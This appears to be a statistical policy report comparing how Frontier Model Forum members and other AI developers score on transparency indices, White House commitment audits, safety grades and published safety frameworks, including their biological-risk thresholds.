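| Safeguards for products and customers | 100% | 96% | 40% |

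Only the three companies in the first column disclose much about how they build models, and one of them, IBM, is a large company. The five in the last column disclose about as little on this as the Forum's members do. The members disclose far more than those five about risks, safeguards and monitoring. The way the Index team collected the answers must explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, since a company's public documents usually cover its policies and safeguards.

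### The spread narrowed, mostly before two of them joined

The members' scores are much closer together than they were in 2023. Their standard deviation has fallen from 14.4 points to 5.1.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| **Average** | **38.0** | **49.6** | **38.4** |
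| **Highest minus lowest** | **42** | **19** | **15** |
| **Standard deviation** | **14.4** | **6.2** | **5.1** |
| Standard deviation without Amazon | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Standard deviation of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Most of the fall in the standard deviation comes from Amazon, whose score rose from 12, for a model still in private preview, to 41. Without Amazon, the standard deviation fell by two points and then rose again, so the overall fall is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks.

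The timing also doesn't fit the idea that membership caused the narrowing. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum after companies had submitted their reports for the 2024 edition, so nearly all of the narrowing happened while two of the five companies were outside the Forum. The three founders in the table, who were members throughout, ended up about as far apart as they started.

After joining the Forum, Amazon went from eight points below the founders' average to about two points below it, while Meta went from 11 points above it to 10 points below. Meta's change is hard to explain as membership pulling companies towards a common level, because Meta ended up almost as far from the average as it started.

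All five members' scores fell between 2024 and 2025. The four non-members that were in both editions (AI21 Labs, IBM, Mistral and Writer) kept almost the same average, about 63, but their standard deviation rose from 8 points to 28 as IBM and Writer improved and Mistral fell sharply. The members' scores thus stayed close together while the non-members' scores spread out. Some of the members' drop may reflect harder questions.

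The order of the five companies almost reversed over the three editions. Meta fell from first of the five in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fourth. Wan and colleagues report that Amazon gained 27 points over that period, Anthropic gained 10 and Google gained one, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. If the companies were converging on a shared standard, their scores would change less as they approached it. Their scores may instead have crossed as some rose and others fell, in which case the spread will widen again.

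Scores on individual subjects suggest that some of the narrowing came from companies publishing less. In the 2023 edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta earned 57% of the points for compute, and the other four companies earned between 0% and 14%. Two years later, Meta earned 22% and the others between 0% and 11%. The compute questions are among those that changed least, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The gap narrowed because Meta disclosed less, and the average of the five fell from 17% to 9%.

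The members' scores for safeguards built into the model moved apart, from a range of 20% to 60% in 2023 to a range of 0% to 80% in 2025. Meta and OpenAI tied for the highest score among the five in 2023, but by 2025 OpenAI had risen to 80% and Meta had dropped to zero. The questions about these safeguards changed more, but a difference in wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### How many of the same facts they publish

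The simple matching coefficient shows whether the members also publish the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI have a coefficient of 0.85 because, on 85 of the 100 indicators, either both earned the point or both missed it.

Some of that agreement is luck. Suppose that one company earns a share *p* of the points and another earns a share *q*, and that each company's points fall on indicators at random. Both will earn a given point with probability *pq*, and both will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For Anthropic and OpenAI, luck alone would produce a coefficient of

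(0.46 × 0.35) + (0.54 × 0.65) = 0.161 + 0.351 ≈ 0.51.

The two companies' agreement therefore exceeds chance by 0.34, out of a possible 0.49. Dividing 0.34 by 0.49 gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.69, known as Cohen's kappa.

| Pairs of companies | Number of pairs | Average coefficient | Expected by luck | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five members | 10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Members without Meta | 6 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
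| Meta and each other member | 4 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| A member and a non-member | 40 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| All eight non-members | 28 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| The five low-scoring non-members | 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Forum members resemble one another more than they resemble other companies, both before and after the correction. The five low-scoring non-members in the last row have a higher raw coefficient than the members, mainly because they leave out so many of the same facts. After the correction, they are nearly as alike as the members even though they share no industry body, so Forum membership may not explain the members' similarity.

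The formula for chance agreement is also too simple because it treats every indicator as equally easy to satisfy. In fact, all 13 companies satisfy some indicators, and none satisfies certain others. Any two companies will agree on these indicators, so even unrelated companies should score somewhat above zero.

Another problem is that companies with very different totals can't have a high coefficient. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, so they must differ on at least 81 indicators. Their coefficient is 0.19, the highest those scores allow, because IBM discloses everything that xAI does. The members' close scores allow an average coefficient of up to 0.93, while the non-members' scores allow only 0.64. The members' average is 53% of the way from the value expected by chance to their maximum, compared with 56% for non-members. Given their total scores, the five members are therefore no more alike in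 what they publish than the non-members are. Much of the members' similarity in content comes from their close totals.

Without Meta, the members get 65% of the way, so the other four do seem to have something more in common.

### Pairs within the Forum

The members' average also hides large differences between pairs. Anthropic discloses 33 of the 35 things that OpenAI discloses, plus 13 others. According to Wan and colleagues, the two exceptions are the terms on which OpenAI pays people who find flaws in its systems and its policy on deleting users' data, which is clearer than Anthropic's. Anthropic did not make clear how a deletion request affects the training data of models it is building or will build later.

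Amazon and Google are also close, with a coefficient of 0.82 (0.63 after the correction), though neither company's disclosures nearly contain the other's.

Meta differs most from the other members, and every pair with a coefficient below 0.7 includes it. Meta and OpenAI score only four points apart but differ on 34 indicators, of which OpenAI discloses 19 and Meta 15. After the correction, Meta resembles Alibaba (0.39) and DeepSeek (0.33) more than it resembles any member of the Forum. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release their model weights, and each earned three of the four points for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned none. Meta's decision to release its weights seems to have influenced what it discloses more than its Forum membership did.

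Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which is a Forum member, are the most similar pair in the whole Index. Their coefficient is 0.88, or 0.71 when corrected for chance, just ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI also have a coefficient of 0.88, but both scored only 14, so a coefficient of 0.76 would be expected by chance.

On average, a pair of members agrees on about 74 indicators. Both companies disclose the information for roughly 25 of those, and neither does for the other 49. The members' disclosure baseline, meaning the items they all disclose, has between nine and 16 items. It includes the four items that all 13 companies publish, the results of capability tests, and at least four of the five items on safeguards for products and customers. It can't exceed 16 because Meta and OpenAI have only 16 disclosures in common.

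The eight non-members have a baseline of at most eight items, which is smaller than the members' baseline. This is partly because a larger group is more likely to include a company that doesn't publish a given item.

### Is the Forum coordinating them?

The simplest explanation for the members' similarity is that the Forum coordinates what they disclose, though Wan and colleagues know of no evidence for this. They think the Forum may still coordinate how members fulfil their promises to governments.

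Forum members differ a good deal in what they disclose about risks and safeguards, although the Forum has worked on both. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a group of biosafety experts from inside and outside the Forum met every two months to identify best practice on threats, tests, risk thresholds and safeguards. If the Forum made its members' disclosures more alike, the effect should be clearest on the subjects it works on.

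| What the company discloses | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of risk tests, at release | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Outside parties it hired to test risks | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| List of safeguards in the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which risk each safeguard addresses | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| How well the safeguards work | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
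| How it protects the model from theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI match on every row, while Meta discloses none of the listed items. The Index covers risks in general rather than biological risks specifically, so members could have standardized their biological tests without changing these rows. Still, if the Forum had coordinated disclosure, more members would presumably have published risk test results at release.

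Risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer would hold back a model or add safeguards, fit the coordination theory better. At least four of the five members disclose theirs, compared with at most three of the eight non-members. The Forum's rule that members publish their safety guidelines could explain this, but the companies also promised to do the same thing at the Seoul summit.

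The members also explain nondisclosure differently. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators. Google did the same for 30 and sometimes gave more specific reasons, such as the lack of a standard way to report environmental impacts. OpenAI wrote only "Not disclosed" for most of the questions about data and compute in its report to Stanford CRFM. If the four companies had coordinated their explanations, they would probably have given more similar ones, but they could still have agreed on what to withhold.

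Google's answers show the most direct signs of influence from industry bodies, but none of these led to a disclosure. For example, Google endorses the Forum's method for measuring training compute. The Index's example of a good answer also refers companies to that method, but only IBM and Writer, which are not Forum members, published their training compute.

In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google was asked how much the people who prepare its training data earn, where they live and what protections they have. Google cited a white paper from Partnership on AI and said it had helped develop guidelines that call for paying workers more than the local living wage. It received no point because it had described a standard instead of its own practice.

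### Other explanations for the resemblance

Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but gain little from a high one, as in the model of a punished low rank. Consistent with this, the members earn most of their points from policies and safeguards, which are easy for them to publish, and very few from data and compute. But proprietary-cost theory predicts the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

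Several companies don't fit the explanation. Meta lost 29 points in one year without any obvious attempt to recover them. xAI is prominent and well funded, but it tied for last place. Wan and colleagues put DeepSeek and Alibaba in the middle group with the five Forum members. Alibaba didn't write a report and apparently didn't respond to the team's draft, so a company can end up in the middle group without much effort to avoid the bottom.

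Microsoft is harder to interpret. It took part in the 2024 edition but declined in 2025, and the Index team didn't score it from public documents. It may have declined because it feared a low rank or because it was busy.

Size could explain why members have the staff to write policies, but it doesn't explain their total scores very well. Wan and colleagues divide the 13 companies into established technology firms and start-ups, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the start-ups. They report an average score of 46.4 for the established firms and 35.6 for the start-ups. The first figure seems to leave out xAI, which they list as an established firm because it now includes X. With xAI counted as an established firm, the averages are 41.0 and 40.4, so size measured this way makes almost no difference.

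The risk of lawsuits is a more convincing explanation for the members' silence about data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and its rivals have presumably noticed. But the five low-scoring non-members disclose even less about how they acquire their data, so legal risk may explain the members' silence without distinguishing them from non-members.

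The remaining explanation is company choice, which Wan and colleagues favour for differences across the whole Index. The members' histories support this, since they faced similar pressures for three years, yet Amazon's score rose 27 points and Meta's fell 23. But "choice" doesn't explain much by itself. Meta presumably had reasons for disclosing less about Llama 4 than about Llama 2, and we can't infer them from the scores.

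Anthropic and OpenAI may resemble each other much more than other Forum members do because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure. Both companies publish long system cards that cover similar subjects.

The evidence favours a mixture of these explanations. Most members have the staff to publish policies and good commercial reasons to withhold facts about data and compute, so their total scores are similar. Their individual strategies, especially Meta's, explain the differences in what they disclose. The Forum may have encouraged members to publish risk thresholds, but the other results in the Index can be explained without it.

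### What 13 companies can support

At first sight, the members' close scores are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Of the 1,287 ways to choose five companies from the 13, only 11 (less than 1%) produce a group whose highest and lowest scores are within 15 points of each other.

But nobody seems to have predicted the pattern in advance. Wan and colleagues grouped the companies by release strategy, customers, headquarters, Forum membership, the EU's Code of Practice and who wrote the report, which makes 13 groups in total. If each group had the same 1-in-117 chance of having scores this close together, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing it in at least one group. This estimate is rough because the groups overlap and vary in size. It also leaves out other patterns the researchers might have found just as interesting, such as members all scoring high or all scoring low.

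The recent narrowing is even weaker evidence, because all five members wrote their own reports in 2024 but the Index team wrote Anthropic's in 2025. If Anthropic had scored three points higher by writing its own report, the members' standard deviation would have been 6.1, almost the same as the year before. With ten more points, it would have been 8.5, and the members' scores would have diverged.

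Microsoft's absence also matters because one more score could noticeably change the spread of such a small group. The next edition will be a better test if it keeps the same questions and includes all six members, because researchers can then check the pattern against new scores, not the ones that suggested it.

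## Scorecards of promises and safety practice, and why rankings differ

Forum members rank in the middle of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but they took the top six places when Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises to the White House. The Index mostly covers how companies build and sell models, while the promises are mostly about safety. The two studies also include almost entirely different non-members.

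### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous behaviour, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated images. The three-page document didn't explain how to tell whether a company had kept them.

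Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. One indicator covered the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams. To meet it, a company had to identify such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a start-up that made the chatbot Pi, met it.

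The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. Agreement corrected for chance was about 0.51, compared with about 0.75 for the Index. The whole team discussed the other 117 decisions and refined its criteria during scoring. A difference of one or two indicators between companies therefore means little.

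| Forum members | Score | Non-members | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | IBM | 53.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Nvidia | 50.0% |
| Google | 76.7% | Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Palantir | 46.7% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Cohere | 43.3% |
| Meta | 66.7% | Scale AI | 40.0% |
| | | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 36.7% each |
| | | Apple | 13.3% |
| **Average** | **74.4%** | **Average** | **40.7%** |

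The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each, but its full list of results gives them higher scores, and only those produce the reported average of 40.7%.

The gap between the two groups is 33.8 percentage points, or about ten indicators out of 30. Members did better on all eight commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Members' average | Non-members' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
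| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
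| Labelling AI-generated content | 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **30** | **22.3** | **12.2** | **10.1** |

Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish anything, so it is the closest to transparency. The two groups' scores on it overlap a good deal. Anthropic earned all seven points, but IBM and Nvidia earned six, as many as Amazon and Google. Cohere, a Canadian developer, earned five, as many as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members' average is higher mainly because companies such as Apple, which earned one point, lower the other group's average.

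### Does membership explain the gap?

Some of the gap is circular because all six Forum members earned points on two indicators by belonging to the Forum. One indicator was whether a company shares non-public safety information with other companies, and the other was whether it belongs to a restricted forum that shares information on risks.

Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so it can explain at most a tenth of the 33.8-point gap. Together, the two indicators account for 5.3 points, or 16% of the gap. They would account for a fifth if no non-member had earned either point, but three earned the first and one earned the second. If Amazon and Meta had never joined the Forum but had done everything else the same, they would have scored 60%, still ahead of IBM.

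Two other scoring choices could distort the comparison. Three indicators cover protecting a model's weights from theft, a protection that makes little sense for a company such as IBM that gives its weights away. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default because it doesn't seem to develop frontier models, but they gave IBM none. They also gave eight companies full marks for labelling AI-generated content because those companies' flagship models don't produce images or audio. Seven of the eight are non-members, so this rule makes the gap with members look smaller.

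| Indicators counted | Members | Non-members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 74.4% | 40.7% | 33.8 |
| Without the two Forum indicators | 72.6% | 42.1% | 30.5 |
| Also without weight security | 76.0% | 46.0% | 30.0 |
| Also without content labelling | 71.4% | 38.1% | 33.3 |

The members hold the top six places in every row, so the result does not depend on these choices. However, the rankings do not show whether the Forum caused this result.

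Companies that signed earlier scored higher on average. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3%. Six of the first seven are members of the Forum, so signing early and being a member are almost the same thing in this sample. The exception, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 36.7%, below the September group's average.

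Inflection's score suggests that signing early was not enough by itself, but Inflection is a poor test. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off for evidence, and the remaining company turned to business customers. It may have had few people left to document what it was doing.

The four founders of the Forum averaged 78.3%, compared with 66.7% for Amazon and Meta, which had been members for only seven months. Membership could have gradually changed companies, or the companies most committed to safety could have founded the Forum. There are no scores from before July 2023 to help distinguish between these explanations.

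Company size doesn't explain much of the difference in scores. Apple and Nvidia are among the most valuable companies in the world, but Apple scored 13.3% and Nvidia 50.0%. Anthropic and OpenAI were far smaller and had the highest scores.

The type of company seems to matter more. The commitments first applied only to models more powerful than any then released, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. All five of these named models came from companies that now belong to the Forum. When the second group signed, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model, but the promises stayed essentially the same. So Palantir and Scale AI signed a document about frontier models, though they mainly sell other things.

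The indicator on safety tests shows how this affects the scores. Five of the six members earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, and none of the ten non-members did. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia had all published safety tests, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point because the tests didn't cover severe risks such as help with biological or chemical weapons. Microsoft missed it for the same reason. Its flagship in the study was Phi-4, a small model, and a company with a modest model has less reason to test for severe risks.

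Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, and they recommend that governments write different commitments for different kinds of company. This better fit probably also explains most of the Forum members' lead, since the members build frontier models and helped shape the promises about them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly. The institute is a US-based non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June.

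The institute's staff collect the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert grades only the areas they know well and decides how much each indicator in an area should count. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, then averages the six areas to get an overall score.

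| Company | Forum member? | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

The four members average 2.07 and the five non-members 0.64. Amazon and Microsoft are not in the ranking.

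Forum members did not always rank above non-members. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Meta fifth of seven companies in its summer edition, behind xAI, and sixth of eight in its winter edition, behind xAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. Meta had been a Forum member for over a year by the winter edition. Since then, its score has risen from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI's has fallen from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai's from 1.12 to 0.88. Meta's rise alone would have been enough to put it in fourth place, as would the other two companies' declines.

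Meta's grades are closer to the non-members' than to the other members' in several areas.

| Area | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta | Five non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F to D− |
| Current harms | C to B− | D− | F to C− |
| Safety frameworks | C to B− | C− | F to D |
| Existential safety | D to D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C− to B | D+ | F to D− |
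| Information sharing | B− to B+ | D+ | D− to D |

Information sharing is the area closest to transparency, and even the three leaders differ in what they publish. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic publishes both its chatbot's standing instructions and a detailed description of how it wants the model to behave. OpenAI publishes only the description, and xAI publishes some of its instructions. Google and Meta publish neither, so xAI discloses more on this point than these two Forum members do.

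Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms. This area includes model test results, lawsuits and military contracts, so a company can't do well in it just by writing policies.

Half of the ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company signed something, submitted a report or answered a questionnaire. One is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence. None of the nine companies did, although Z.ai's chief executive signed it. For another indicator, on reporting incidents, the panel's evidence on Anthropic and OpenAI includes the Forum's agreement to share information. The result therefore includes some credit for membership, as in the White House study.

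Some of the Forum members' current lead may come from answering a questionnaire that most other companies ignored. In April 2026 the institute sent each company 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside tests, gave the answers to the panel and published them. All four Forum members replied, but only one of the five other companies, Z.ai, did. A year earlier, only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu replied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), so three of the four members had not taken part. xAI's grade fell to an F in the same edition in which it stopped answering, though the reviewers also had many other complaints about it.

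Country also complicates the comparison, because all the Forum's members are American, while three of the five non-members are Chinese and one is French. The institute gave its panel a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies may respond more to draft laws and official standards than to voluntary promises. The summary probably helps, but xAI is still the only American non-member.

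Small changes in grade don't mean much. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed.

### The Seoul promises and SaferAI's ratings

The simplest way to score the Seoul promises of May 2024 is to check which of the 16 original signatories have published a safety framework.

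All six Forum members have published frameworks. Of the other ten original signatories, only Cohere, xAI, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates are listed in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Mistral and Z.ai signed in Seoul but still had no framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. If publishing were unrelated to membership, there would be a 2.6% chance that all six members were among the ten companies that published. But the Forum requires members to publish guidelines on frontier risks, so this doesn't show that membership led them to publish when they otherwise wouldn't have.

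*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, a much higher bar than publishing a framework. The 12 include those of Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16 signatories. The criteria come from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

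Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Earlier ratings from SaferAI, published in July 2025, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Members again scored higher than xAI, but Google DeepMind did so by only two points. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these numbers may be out of date.

On some criteria, non-members did better than most members. Stelling and colleagues looked for an executive responsible for risk, and gave Anthropic 75% for describing such a role in detail. The only others they credited were Microsoft, Cohere and G42, which got 25% each for mentioning something similar.

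Their results also show that the frameworks are less alike than their similar subject matter suggests. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic. Other companies must therefore have made commitments that Anthropic hasn't, because copying from them would add nothing if their frameworks were just shorter versions of Anthropic's.

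The AI Safety Index is not fully independent of SaferAI's ratings. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, though its own panel assigns the grades. Their agreement in ranking Anthropic and OpenAI highest is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### The rankings side by side

| Company | Forum member? | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | White House promises, 2024 | AI Safety Index, 2026 (A = 4.0) |
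|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 46 | 80.0% | 2.66 |
| Google | Yes | 41 | 76.7% | 2.01 |
| Amazon | Yes | 39 | 66.7% | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | 83.3% | 2.28 |
| Meta | Yes | 31 | 66.7% | 1.32 |
| IBM | No | 95 | 53.3% | – |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | – | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | – | 0.87 |
| Mistral | No | 18 | – | 0.33 |
| xAI | No | 14 | – | 0.65 |

IBM is the only company outside the Forum that both the Transparency Index and the White House study scored. It scored higher than all five Forum members in the Index and lower than all six in the White House study. Every other difference between the two studies' results on non-members arises because they compared Forum members with different companies.

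The choice of companies strongly affects the rankings. If the Transparency Index had left out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, Forum members would have taken the top four places, with Meta one point behind DeepSeek. The AI Safety Index omits all three. For the eight companies in both indices, the rank correlation is 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship), which is fairly close for rankings with such different methods.

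Ratings of companies' environmental and social performance disagree in a similar way. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared ratings from six agencies and found that the correlation between any two agencies' ratings averaged only 0.54. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement (how an agency judges a company on a subject), 38% to scope (which subjects an agency covers) and 6% to weight (how much each subject counts).

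No one has done the same calculation for AI scorecards, and the scorecards have too few companies in common to do it well. But the three parts still help explain IBM's scores of 95 and 53.3%.

Most of the difference is probably due to the scorecards covering different subjects. IBM earned all of the Transparency Index's 34 points for data, computing power and other upstream resources, but the White House commitments include nothing on these subjects. They cover red-teaming, the security of model weights and rewards for people who find flaws, and IBM earned none of the eight points for those. This difference helps OpenAI, which earned at most three of the 34 points for resources but all five points for red-teaming and rewards.

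Weighting makes little difference to the results, at least in the White House study. The study scores public reporting on seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws on only two. If all eight commitments counted equally, the gap between members and non-members would grow slightly, to about 37 points, and Microsoft would overtake Google, but members would still take the top six places.

A company's score depends on how a study measures a practice, even when two studies ask about nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues gave Google and Meta a point for outside red-teaming, partly because both had taken part in a public hacking event, but gave Amazon none. The Transparency Index team asked which outside parties a company had hired to test for risks, and gave the point to Amazon but not to Google or Meta. IBM had hired an outside firm to attack its model, but Wang and colleagues gave it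 no point because IBM hadn't described how the exercise worked.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to rate it higher on specific subjects. The AI Safety Index could have this problem, because its experts give one grade per area and can weigh the evidence as they like. Anthropic came first in five of the six areas and may well deserve to, but yes-or-no questions leave less room for a company's reputation to affect its score.

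Some of the disagreement also reflects real changes in what companies disclosed between studies. Wang and colleagues scored Meta on Llama 3.3, which had a model card with results on weapons and cybersecurity risks. The Transparency Index scored Meta on Llama 4, which it released without a technical report.

### What holds under every scorecard

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs disclose much more than Forum members do, so members are not more transparent than other companies on every scorecard. The three companies also earned 67% of the Transparency Index's points for risks, compared with 40% for the members, so members don't always publish more about risk in general either.

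However, Forum members are more likely than other companies to publish how they test for severe risks or plan to manage them. In the White House study, five of six members reported tests for such risks, compared with none of the ten non-members. All six members published the framework they had promised in Seoul, compared with four of the other ten signatories. In the Transparency Index, at least four of five members disclosed the level of risk at which they would act, compared with at most three of eight non-members. In the AI Safety Index, even Meta had a better grade for risk assessment than any non-member.

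This is weak evidence of the quality of what they publish, since even Anthropic met only about a third of SaferAI's standard. It also doesn't show whether the Forum is responsible. The best comparison would be with frontier developers that never joined, and xAI is the clearest example. It has published a safety framework and has the highest grades among the non-members in the AI Safety Index for both frameworks and risk assessment. Building frontier models therefore seems to push a company towards this kind of disclosure even outside the Forum. xAI still does worse than every member in both areas, but with only one such company, we can't separate the effect of staying out of the Forum from the effect of how Elon Musk runs his businesses.

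## Comparing safety frameworks, system cards and incident reports

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including all six Forum members, had published a safety framework. The frameworks have similar headings, but the companies differ on what a model must be able to do before they act and on how firmly they commit to acting. Their system cards and their accounts of a run of incidents in 2026 also differ more than they appear to.

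### What the frameworks have in common

The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) checks the 12 frameworks for nine elements. The table splits the results by Forum membership.

| Element | Forum members (of 6) | Others (of 6) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model is released | 6 | 6 | None |
| Internal or outside oversight | 6 | 6 | None |
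| A process for updating the framework | 6 | 6 | None |
| Security of model weights | 6 | 5 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Timing of tests | 6 | 3 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting release | 6 | 3 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 6 | 1 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

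A capability threshold is a risk threshold defined by what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The last row matters because a test done with little effort can make a dangerous model look harmless.

The members' frameworks contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, and the other companies' contain 36. The members' frameworks are also more similar to one another, with an average matching coefficient on these nine elements of 0.96 for pairs of members and 0.66 for pairs of non-members.

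The list favours Forum members, though. METR began the comparison in August 2024 by describing what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, so those three were bound to do well. All three belong to the Forum, and they were the only signatories with detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit. A list based on the frameworks of xAI and Magic would probably have included numerical benchmarks, which those two rely on much more than most of the others do.

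The better evidence of convergence comes from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which wrote their frameworks later. Together, their frameworks include 26 of a possible 27 elements (nine per framework). The three companies may have copied the founders, followed the guidance in the Forum's technical reports, or found the same structure sensible. G42's framework has all nine elements, although G42 doesn't belong to the Forum.

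xAI has six of the nine. It sets thresholds and conditions for halting a release, but METR found no timetable for its tests and no promise to draw out a model's full abilities. Amazon is the only member that shares one of xAI's gaps, since neither sets conditions for halting development.

The companies also differ in which dangers they cover. Eleven of the 12 frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, and 11 cover cyberattacks. Five of the six members, all but Meta, cover AI that automates AI research, but Magic is the only non-member that does. Two non-members, xAI and Naver, cover loss of control. Google is the only member that lists it as a separate threat, which it calls misalignment.

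Cohere's framework is hardly comparable to the others, because it covers malware, child sexual abuse material, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are the risks one would expect a company selling to businesses to worry about. IBM has no framework for severe risks, even though it earned 95 points in the Transparency Index. According to METR, it has only summarised its existing governance practices.

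### Different thresholds under the same heading

METR's table records whether a company has capability thresholds, but not where it sets them. Biological weapons thresholds are the easiest to compare because so many companies have them.

| Company | Whom the model would have to help | How much it would have to help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly" |
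| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| Google | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific or technical education | "Meaningful uplift" with a known threat |
| G42 | One person with introductory biology | Enough to help develop a weapon |

These are the levels at which each company first promises much stronger safeguards, or the nearest equivalent. Anthropic's level comes from version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced.

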